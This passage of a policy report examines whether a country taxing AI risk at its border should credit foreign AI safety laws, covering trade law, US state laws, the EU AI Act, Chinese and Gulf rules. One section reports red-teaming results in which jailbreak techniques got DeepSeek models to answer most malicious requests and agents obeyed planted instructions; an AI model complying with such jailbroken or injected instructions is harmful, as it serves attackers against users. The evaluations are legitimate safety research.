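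Argentina applied stricter tax and financial rules to suppliers from countries that didn't share tax information with it, and Panama challenged those rules in a dispute that ended in 2016. A panel found the services "like" because the difference in treatment depended on origin. The Appellate Body overturned this finding because the panel hadn't established that origin was the only basis for the difference. But it also said that a government's regulatory aims are not a separate factor in deciding whether treatment is less favourable. So if the models are like, an importing country would probably have to defend the discount under an exception.

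GATS has an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, but none like the natural resources exception that the United States used in the shrimp dispute. Like that one, the health exception is subject to a ban on arbitrary discrimination. Necessity is hard to show, because a complaining country can point to less restrictive alternatives. B would seem to have a strong argument that officials could have examined its developer's model instead of dismissing the whole country.

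A credit for a foreign tax may be easier to justify under GATS, which lets a country treat other countries differently if the difference results from an agreement on avoiding double taxation. A credit written into a tax treaty might qualify. This exception probably wouldn't cover a discount for a safety standard, which has little to do with double taxation.

Equal treatment means that every exporting country should face the same questions, evidence requirements and deadlines, and receive reasons if it fails. The importing country shouldn't negotiate with its allies first and leave everyone else to pay the full charge for years. These duties have been harder to enforce since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals. Even so, an importing country that ignored them would give its trading partners a good excuse to retaliate.

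### An equivalence clause in an AI law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) already has a small equivalence clause. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which sets out the law's reporting rules, lets a state office designate federal incident-reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, but it must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates New York's law.

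*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the American law firm Cooley, calls this "federal reciprocity", although the federal government doesn't have to promise anything in return. The arrangement is really an equivalence determination that covers only incident reports and only federal rules, so a developer couldn't use it to substitute reports made under the EU's AI Act.

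The clause would still be a good model for a border charge. New York keeps its power to punish developers that take the federal route, and it sees the same reports as the federal authorities. An importing country could likewise require any developer that claims the discount to send copies of its safety reports, and charge the full amount plus a penalty if the developer breaks the foreign rule.

### Six questions for an AI regime

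An importing country could ask the following questions in order. Officials can answer the first three mainly by reading the law, which takes little effort. The fourth and fifth need evidence from abroad. The sixth concerns the importing country's own procedure, which it should settle before recognising any other country's rules.

1. Is the rule binding? A regulator or court must be able to penalise a developer that breaks it. The rule may let developers write their own safety plans if they then have to follow them. A voluntary promise isn't enough, because a developer can abandon it when it becomes expensive. Officials should also look for waivers and for other laws that take priority.

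2. Does it cover models sold abroad? If a law applies only to the home market, a developer could sell a version with weaker safeguards elsewhere. The exporting country could close this gap, as Japan did for personal data. Before the EU recognised its data protection law in 2019, Japan adopted supplementary rules for data arriving from the EU. Without such a change, a developer should have to prove that it sells the same version in both markets.

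3. Does it address the risk being charged? Officials should answer separately for each harm that the border charge covers. A rule against the theft of dangerous models may deserve a discount on the part of the charge for large-scale misuse, but not on the part for everyday fraud.

4. Is it enforced? Useful evidence includes inspections, investigations, published decisions and the size of penalties. In the example in section 4, guarding a model against theft cost €8 million. A developer that expected to pay a single €1 million fine for leaving the model unguarded would save €7 million by breaking the rule. A new law has no enforcement record, so the importing country could start with provisional recognition and a small discount.

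5. Do tests of the models show lower risk? Evaluators should run the same tests on models from the exporting country and on equally capable models from elsewhere.

6. How will the importing country review and withdraw recognition? It should set a date for the next review, name the events that would bring the review forward, and say how much notice developers will get.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the importing country shouldn't recognise the regime for that risk. A developer could still apply on its own, for the reasons given below.

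The fifth question comes closest to what the importing country wants to know, but tests reveal little about rare failures (see section 4). Suppose 15% of misuse attempts succeed against unregulated models and 6% against regulated ones. Evaluators would need about 180 attempts on each group of models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, they would need about 23,500 attempts on each group for the same chance. A poor result should therefore count heavily against recognition, while a good one should count as modest support.

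Good results may also have nothing to do with the law, because a cautious developer might have taken the same precautions without it. This doesn't matter much for the discount on the model that the evaluators tested, since the reason for its safety doesn't change how safe it is. But recognising a country also covers models that nobody has tested yet. For those models, the importing country depends on the law to keep standards up when a developer becomes less cautious.

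Under the RAISE Act, the New York office must revoke its designation of a federal rule if the rule no longer meets the conditions. The EU's data rules similarly require the Commission to repeal, amend or suspend its decision if a country no longer protects data adequately. The Commission must also monitor developments and review each decision at least every four years, which is a long time in AI. The EU's 2021 decisions on the United Kingdom had an expiry date, so the Commission had to act to keep them in force. An AI decision could expire after two years and be reviewed sooner if the law changes or a serious accident occurs. The importing country should normally give a few months' notice of withdrawal and let developers keep past discounts, unless they obtained them by misleading officials.

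### Should the decision cover a country, a developer or a model?

Under its original shrimp ban, the United States mostly assessed countries rather than individual shipments. It exempted some products, such as farmed shrimp, but kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used a turtle excluder device. Under later guidelines, such shrimp could enter. An American court held that this part of the guidelines contradicted the statute, although the Appellate Body found in 2001 that the court's decision hadn't changed how the measure worked. A country crediting foreign AI safety rules would face a similar choice between assessing countries and assessing developers, because a careful developer may be based in a country with no safety law.

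| Decision by | What officials examine | Cost | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Laws and their enforcement | Low, since one decision covers many developers | A careless developer gets the discount, or a careful one elsewhere doesn't |
| Developer | Safety plan, security and compliance record | Moderate | A good company releases a weak model |
| Model | The version on sale, with its safeguards | High, since every major update may need a new decision | Tests miss a rare failure or go out of date |

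In a hypothetical case, countries A and B each have five developers, and each developer owes €20 million before any discount. The discount is 30%, or €6 million. A has a good safety law, which four of its developers obey. B has no law, but one of its developers takes the same precautions voluntarily. If the importing country recognises A and not B, it wrongly gives the discount to the developer in A that disobeys the law and wrongly refuses it to the careful developer in B, so its errors total €12 million.

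Reviewing all ten developers at €1 million each would cost €10 million. If the reviewers made no mistakes, this would be slightly worthwhile, because it would correct €12 million of errors. If they misjudged one developer in ten, it would correct only €6 million. If each developer had four models, reviewing every model at €1 million each would cost €40 million.

Deciding by country first and then reviewing only the doubtful cases would be much cheaper. The careful developer in country B would apply for a review and could pay for it. Officials might learn from incident reports and audits that the fifth developer in country A was breaking the law, though they would sometimes miss this. The two reviews would cost €2 million and could correct both mistakes.

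Existing systems already combine decisions about a country with requirements for individual businesses. The United States decides whether a country's meat inspection system is equivalent to its own, and the foreign government then certifies the individual plants that may export. The EU's current data arrangement with the United States covers only companies that sign up and commit to its principles. This approach should be easier for frontier AI than for meat because there are only a few developers to examine.

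The right level of assessment also depends on the harm. A developer could lose control of a model before release, so that risk depends largely on the developer's security and internal controls. Misuse depends more on the product, since a company can sell the same model with strict filters to the public and looser ones to businesses. The importing country could therefore review the developer for the risk of losing control and test particular versions for the risk of misuse.

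### How EU and American rules would do

The table applies the first four questions to five regimes as they stood in early December 2026, on the assumption that the border charge covers loss of control and misuse.

| Regime | Status | Binding? | Covers models sold abroad? | Covers the risk charged? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Yes | Only if also sold in the EU | Large-scale risks | Too early to tell |
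| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | If California's law also applies to the model | Catastrophic risks | Short record |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | From that date | If developed, deployed or operating in New York | Catastrophic risks | Not yet |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | From that date | If Illinois' law also applies to the model | Similar to the other two states | Not yet |
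| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No | Not relevant | Some of the same risks | No |

The EU AI Act comes closest to passing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as risks to assess. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in this report's example, with a worldwide turnover of €3 billion, the limit would be €90 million.

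The EU AI Act covers models sold in the EU, including those from American developers, but not models sold only elsewhere. If an American developer sells the same version in the EU and in the importing country, its compliance with the Act is good evidence of safety, even though the United States has no comparable federal law. The importing country should accept that evidence, because the rules that make a developer careful don't have to come from its home government.

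California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost the same scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both laws use the same computing threshold for frontier models and place extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold is 10²⁶ calculations in training, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A border charge that started at the EU's level would therefore cover some models that the state laws leave out.

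According to Mondaq, the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition covers loss of control well, but it doesn't cover a criminal who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners one at a time, so a developer should still pay the part of the charge that reflects everyday fraud.

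According to Cooley, New York also requires large developers to send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, as California does. These reports are valuable for judging the risk of loss of control because they may reveal a danger before the developer sells anything.

The weak point of these state laws is that developers write their own safety frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that large developers in New York must publish, implement and follow a framework. That makes the promise binding, but two developers can obey the law while promising very different precautions. Recognizing the state law should therefore be only a first step, and the size of the discount should depend on the developer's own framework. Under Safe Harbour, companies also made promises that regulators could enforce.

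Enforcement is another concern. New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and the state has opened its registration portal. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a late amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of just over $500 million, and trivial for the largest companies. Bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

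Illinois could supply better evidence. Its law has similar requirements and adds independent safety compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An importing country could ask developers for the audit reports and would then have less to investigate itself, but it shouldn't give Illinois' law extra credit for the audits until the first reports exist. The same article reports that New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks.

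The White House accord fails the first question. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September and that it isn't legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could keep the promise and still produce results that can't be compared.

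A signatory could still use its auditor's report to support an individual application. So could a company that didn't sign, such as Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the meeting. The importing country would credit companies for their precautions rather than for signing, which is also easier to defend as equal treatment.

It is too early to answer the fifth question convincingly for any of the five laws. Two haven't taken effect, and the others are too recent to tell whether they have made models safer. On present evidence, the EU AI Act deserves provisional recognition for loss of control and large-scale misuse. California's law deserves it too, for developers whose own frameworks are strong enough, and New York and Illinois could follow once their laws are in force. Any discount should be small for now. The same questions apply to China and the Gulf states, whose rules the next two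 sections examine.

### State laws without a federal law

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026, so an importing country has to decide whether a state's law can count. There is good precedent for counting it. The GDPR lets the Commission recognise a territory or a sector within a country. The SPS Agreement requires importing countries to take account of disease-free regions, so an outbreak in one part of a country needn't stop exports from the rest of it. An equivalence determination also requires no treaty, so the importing country can recognise California's law without negotiating with California or Washington.

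However, a developer's location is a poor guide to whether it qualifies. The National Law Review notes that the RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, and that companies headquartered elsewhere aren't exempt. A Texas developer with customers in New York may be subject to the law, while a New York company that only buys AI services is not. The importing country should ask each American developer which state laws bind it and for which models.

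Several state laws will often apply to a large developer at once. The developer then has to meet the strictest version of each duty, which for now would mean New York's reporting deadline and Illinois' audits. Officials should assess these duties together and give one discount. If they gave a separate discount for each state, a developer could claim three discounts for a single safety framework.

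The greater difficulty is that the federal government may override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts so far: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House framework for legislation, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. None of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that a president or agency has no power to override state law.

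Congress could do this through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). As introduced in July, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would preserve more protective state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

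Even Trahan's version would require someone to decide which state laws are "more protective", which is much the same problem an importing country faces. New York's shorter reporting deadline looks more protective than California's, but a federal law might combine a longer deadline with stronger audits. Officials would have to weigh one safeguard against another, and a developer might not know for years which rules it had to obey.

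Some in the United States support a national AI law that leaves room for the states. In November, the National Governors Association asked for the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which the head of a technology trade group wanted one harmonised standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. A Utah legislator replied that a three-year ban on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI".

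An importing country can avoid taking sides in this argument by recognising the duties that bind a developer today and automatically reviewing that decision if a federal law displaces them. If the federal law is as strong, American developers keep the discount and have to prove compliance with only one set of rules. If Congress removes the states' audits and reporting duties without replacing them, the country discount should end after the notice period, and developers that voluntarily keep up the same precautions would have to apply individually.

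## Would China's AI rules earn a credit?

China regulates AI services more directly than most countries, but its main rules protect the public inside China, while a border charge applies to services that Chinese developers sell abroad. As of early December 2026, the regime as a whole would fail the second of the six questions in section 5, whether the rules cover exported models. A Chinese developer could still earn a discount by proving what precautions it takes itself. China has no known AI risk tax, so there is no foreign payment to credit.

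This result doesn't depend on treating China differently. The EU has recognised China's carbon market, and an importing country could recognise a Chinese safety rule on the same terms as any other country's.

### What Chinese law requires

The central text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Seven agencies issued it, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to the translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws, providers must use lawful training data, act against discrimination, protect personal information and label generated images and video. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Providers must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service, and report the case.

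Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Officials can inspect any provider covered by the measures and demand that it explain its training data and algorithms.

Later rules cover narrower subjects. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and machine-readable labels in the file. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fines and added an article on AI, but that article mainly commits the state to support research and supervise risks. In March 2026, regulators issued rules that require organisations doing ethically risky AI work to set up ethics committees and review that work (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Some work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health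 also needs an expert review.

China's newest rules on AI services concern chatbots that imitate human companions. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five agencies issued the rules and they took effect on 15 July. According to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, they limit how models may behave and make providers liable for breaches.

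| Rule | Who enforces it | Main subject | Does it reach services sold only abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | CAC and other agencies | Content, data, illegal use | No |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Mainly CAC | Deception by synthetic content | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | CAC, police and others | Network security | If the network is in China |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Several regulators | Ethical risks of AI work | Possibly |
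| Rules on human-like services (2026) | CAC and other agencies | Emotional dependence, manipulation | Probably not |

Other Chinese documents address more dangerous systems but aren't binding. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September and extended it to AI agents and open-source models. The framework is guidance, so it fails the first question, as the White House accord does. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark is also being developed, but the concerns it mentions are data leaks and false answers, not loss of control.

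### An exported model can fall outside the rules

Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A company that built a model in Hangzhou and sold it only in the importing country would have no duties under the measures, however dangerous the model was. The exclusion also covers models that a developer uses only internally, even though the developer might first lose control of a model during internal use.

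Chinese rules apply according to where the customer is, much as the border charge does. Under Article 20, the authorities can block a foreign service that reaches Chinese users and breaks the rules. An American chatbot offered to the Chinese public therefore has to meet Chinese standards, while a Chinese chatbot offered only to Americans does not. Such limits are normal in laws that protect the local public, and the EU AI Act has a similar one. But this means that compliance with Chinese law is little evidence about the product that the importing country is charging for.

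One objection is that China's leading developers also sell at home, where some of their duties concern training, including the choice of data, and these affect a model wherever the company sells it. The objection is weaker for misuse, because the most relevant duties concern how a company runs its service. A developer can monitor users and report their crimes in China but do neither abroad, even with the same model.

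ByteDance, for example, offers the video editor Jianying in China and a sister product, CapCut, abroad. China's labelling rules cover Jianying but apparently not CapCut, so an importing country would have to ask ByteDance how it labels CapCut's output.

Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Precautions against theft of the weights also lose their value once anyone can download them.

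China could close the gap with a supplementary rule for exports, as Japan did for personal data. Just deleting the words "mainland PRC" would be a poor solution, because China's political content rules would also apply to services for foreign customers. An importing country should ask only for the rules that reduce the harms it charges for, such as those requiring action against criminal users and safety assessments of exported models.

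### Do the new export controls fill the gap?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described this as a proposal on 3 December. One part, already in force, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) cautions that which activities they must register is unsettled.

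The draft addresses frontier risk more directly than anything else in Chinese law. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the proposed bans include AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) or copying itself. A frontier model's core technology would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers set in training), or placed in the top ten of a leading ranking. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

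However, the ministry exempts the services that a border charge would cover. It told reporters, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, that letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection between programs) doesn't count as exporting technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, explains that these users receive the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The exemption mentions only restricted models, so it's unclear whether a company could sell access to a prohibited one.

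The controls also differ from a safety standard in that they govern who may obtain a technology and don't require its developer to make it safer. A Chinese laboratory could legally keep a model that was able to escape its sandbox, and the controls would not reduce the risk of escape. One criterion could even penalise safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the top-ten test may use rankings of safety performance, so a developer could need a licence because its model was among the safest.

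Early experience suggests registration is quick. By 22 October, six days after the requirement began, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited by IT之家. That left little time for a serious safety review. Colville thinks the government's priority is to monitor exports rather than obstruct them.

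The draft's thresholds also matter for the design of the border charge. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ training calculations, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. A charge that started at California's threshold of 10²⁶ would apply to none of these models, so there would be nothing to credit. One that started at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the largest. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters. Many Chinese developers use designs that activate only a small part of the model for each task, so a count of calculations can understate these models' capabilities.

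### Political content, misuse and loss of control

The third question is whether the rules address the harm that the importing country charges for. Article 4 of the Interim Measures starts with "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The border charge doesn't cover any of this. Stopping a chatbot from criticising the Chinese government does nothing to reduce fraud, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a developer should get no discount for it.

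The overlap is greater on misuse. The same article bans content that promotes terrorism or violence, and the duty to act against users who break the law covers ordinary fraud. Labels may also make it harder to pass off a synthetic video as real, though determined fraudsters will try to remove them. China's domestic rules arguably go further on harm to individual users than the American state laws, which concentrate on catastrophes.

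China's rules are much weaker on large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. The security assessment in Article 17 depends on whether a service can influence the public, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A specialised model that finds flaws in banking software might be very dangerous without influencing public opinion. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says China's earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data protection, and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

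The ethics rules of March 2026 are the best candidate for a binding duty on frontier risk, because they apply to AI work and not only to services for the Chinese public. A review committee could ask whether a model might escape control. But the rules, as Latham & Watkins describe them, don't clearly require a developer to test for this, protect the model's weights or stop the release of a model that fails. The July rules on human-like services deal with a different danger. China therefore seems to have adopted no clear duty of this kind by early December, although a ministry could have issued unpublished instructions.

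New legislation may change that. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the commission was speeding up laws to supervise AI from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* adds that the plans include safety standards covering a model's whole life and transition periods for companies. Wang also said that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If China enacts these duties and applies them to exported models, they could pass the first three questions. Until then, the plans shouldn't earn a discount, since they don't oblige anyone to be careful.

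### What the enforcement record proves

China fails the second question, but its enforcement record still matters for developers that apply on their own and for a later decision if China extends its rules.

China has a longer enforcement record than the American states. Mills reports that CAC sanctioned Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. ByteDance owns both, so the regulator was willing to act against one of the country's largest technology companies. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes stricter enforcement during the year, driven by the labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

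Under the Interim Measures, officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. A hypothetical developer earning €1 billion a year in China would lose about €2.7 million in revenue for each day of suspension, much more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

This is good evidence that Chinese companies have to take their regulator seriously, but poor evidence about frontier safety, because a badly secured model is harder to spot than a missing label on a video. A credit would also face the problem that brought down Safe Harbour. Chinese courts aren't independent of the Communist Party, so a foreign government would struggle to find out whether officials had exempted a favoured model, and nobody could easily challenge the exemption.

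### Tests of Chinese models

The best-known public comparisons date from 2025 and are unfavourable to Chinese models. In January of that year, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 harmful requests from a standard set, using an automated method to get around its safeguards. All 50 attempts succeeded, compared with 26% of the same requests on OpenAI's o1-preview.

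In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a larger evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it was tested against. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

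These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that Chinese law made the models unsafe. In the Cisco test, Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model with downloadable weights, failed 96% of the time. A test of 50 requests per model is too small to distinguish that result from DeepSeek's. The developers' priorities, or the decision to publish weights, may explain more of the differences than the developers' nationality does. The second evaluation also came from a government that competes with China in AI, so an importing country would want someone else to repeat it.

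The results do count against one argument for recognising the regime, that strict content rules make models safer in general. DeepSeek was subject to those rules, but its models still answered most malicious requests. In the American government's evaluation, they also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. We would expect both findings if developers worked harder on political content than on misuse, though they don't prove that developers did.

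Neither test measured loss of control, and both used models that DeepSeek has since replaced. A decision made now would need the same tests on current models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 series. Evaluators should test both the downloadable weights and the service each company sells, because the service may have extra filters. If the failure rates still differed as much as 94% and 8%, a few dozen attempts on each model would be enough to show the difference.

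### What outside checks would China accept?

Foreign evaluators can run some checks without Beijing's permission, by downloading open weights or paying for ordinary access to a service. This makes resistance to misuse easier to test in many Chinese models than in closed American ones. Chinese developers that sell the same version of a model in the EU can also offer their compliance with the AI Act as evidence, as American developers can. The Act's duties on systemic risk should apply to the largest Chinese models.

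Loss of control is harder to check from outside, because evaluators would need to see how a company secures and uses its models before release. The Interim Measures require officials who inspect a provider to keep state and commercial secrets confidential, so CAC probably wouldn't hand its findings to a foreign tax authority. The new export rules could be another obstacle, because sending unreleased weights to an evaluator abroad might count as a technology export. The commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for joint research and work on international standards, among other cases, but its list doesn't mention safety evaluation.

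An agreement on company audits offers a more hopeful precedent. For years China refused to let American inspectors examine the work of accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in the United States. It allowed inspections in Hong Kong in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. A similar arrangement for AI could let evaluators test unreleased models on the developer's own computers in Hong Kong, without taking the weights away. But the incentive would be far weaker, because a discount of a few million euros is worth much less to a company than its stock market listing.

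Chinese officials have at least asked for cooperation. According to Báo Mới, Wang called on countries to share information about vulnerabilities and build trust in one another's AI systems. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI risks and incidents. An importing country could seek a similar channel and use what it learns about incidents when it reviews a discount, but it would still need access to the models.

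### Two readings of the regime, and the credit each supports

On one reading, China already regulates its AI developers more strictly than most countries do. The regulator can inspect their training data, demand an assessment and shut down a service, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes this view, comparing the system to a gate that powerful models must pass before release. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers.

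The other reading is that the rules serve mainly to control information. The order of Article 4, the trigger for security assessments, and the enforcement record, which mostly concerns labels, all support it. One could reasonably reply that motives don't matter. If a filter that a company installed to please the censors also blocks bomb-making instructions, fewer people get them. An importing country should accept that reply where tests confirm such a benefit, but the 2025 tests did not confirm it.

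The two readings differ more in their view of China than in the discount they support. Suppose a Chinese developer owes €20 million at the border, €15 million for loss of control and €5 million for misuse (all invented figures, as in section 3). The favourable reading supports a small provisional discount on the misuse charge, perhaps 10% or €500,000, if the developer proves that it monitors foreign users and acts against criminals among them as it must at home. It supports no discount on the loss-of-control charge, because a regulator's power to intervene does not oblige the developer to prevent the danger. The sceptical reading supports no discount on either charge, so the developer would owe the full €20 million.

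Under either reading, the developer could save more through an individual review, in which evaluators would test its current models and inspect its security. If they found precautions that justified a 30% discount on the whole charge, the developer would save €6 million. That discount would replace the €500,000 one, and it wouldn't depend on what the Chinese government meant its rules to do.

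## Would the Gulf states' AI regimes earn a credit?

As of early December 2026, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would earn no credit for their own AI rules. Neither country appears to tax AI risk, and neither seems to have a binding rule that makes developers test frontier models or keep them under control. But unlike China, both want to host computing power for American developers. OpenAI and several partners announced a very large data centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Saudi Arabia is also courting AI companies, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). When an American model answers European customers from a server in the Gulf, several governments have some authority over it, and the importing country has to decide whose taxes and rules count.

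### Binding law and declarations

As far as public sources show, the UAE had no general AI law in late 2026. The laws that bind AI companies there cover related subjects. A 2021 federal law protects personal data, and another from the same year punishes hacking and online fraud. The second law applies to the person who commits the fraud and doesn't require developers to make their chatbots harder to use for it, so it earns no discount on the charge for misuse.

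The Gulf states' closest thing to binding AI regulation applies only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial law. Since 2023, the centre has regulated autonomous systems that process personal data. A company that uses such a system for high-risk work needs certification and must appoint an officer responsible for it. But the rule mainly protects privacy, and it doesn't apply to a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

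Saudi Arabia's position is similar. Its personal data law allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million). Its National Cybersecurity Authority sets binding security controls for cloud companies that serve government bodies or critical infrastructure. A developer that kept its model on such a cloud would get some protection against theft. A data centre that rented only to foreign AI companies would probably fall outside these controls.

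Both governments have also published documents about AI that bind no developer. The UAE's 2024 AI charter lists 12 principles, including safety and human oversight, but sets no penalty for ignoring them. In August 2026 the Saudi cabinet approved the statute of a UNESCO-sponsored centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh. The statute regulates the centre, not AI developers, although Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) describes it as a legal and regulatory framework.

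The most relevant Saudi document is the Saudi Data and AI Authority's National AI Risk Management Framework of September 2026. Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, describes it as a single method to help government agencies and companies identify, assess, treat and monitor AI risks. A company that followed it would at least have a written risk assessment to show an evaluator. But the framework appears to be guidance, so it fails the first of the six questions in section 5, whether a rule is binding. The data and cybercrime laws are binding, but they fail the third question because they don't address the risks that the border charge covers.

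This leaves an individual application as the only route to a credit for a model built in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, makes ALLaM. Some of these models may be too small to owe the charge. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is less than half the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, though newer models could be above it.

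### A Saudi data centre under foreign law

Saudi Arabia might one day let another country's law into its data centres. In April 2025 its communications regulator consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which seems still to have been a draft in early December 2026. It describes three kinds of data centre:

- A private hub is for the exclusive use of a foreign government, under that country's law and with privileges like those of an embassy.
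- A company runs an extended hub under the law of a foreign country that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' content, and the law of a chosen foreign state governs that content.

If Saudi Arabia enacted this draft, a hub would have whatever AI rules came with the foreign law governing it. A hub under American federal law would currently have no frontier safety duties. A hub under the law of an EU country is a harder case, because the draft deals mainly with control over data. A clause that puts customers' content under French law, for example, doesn't obviously make anyone responsible for testing the model.

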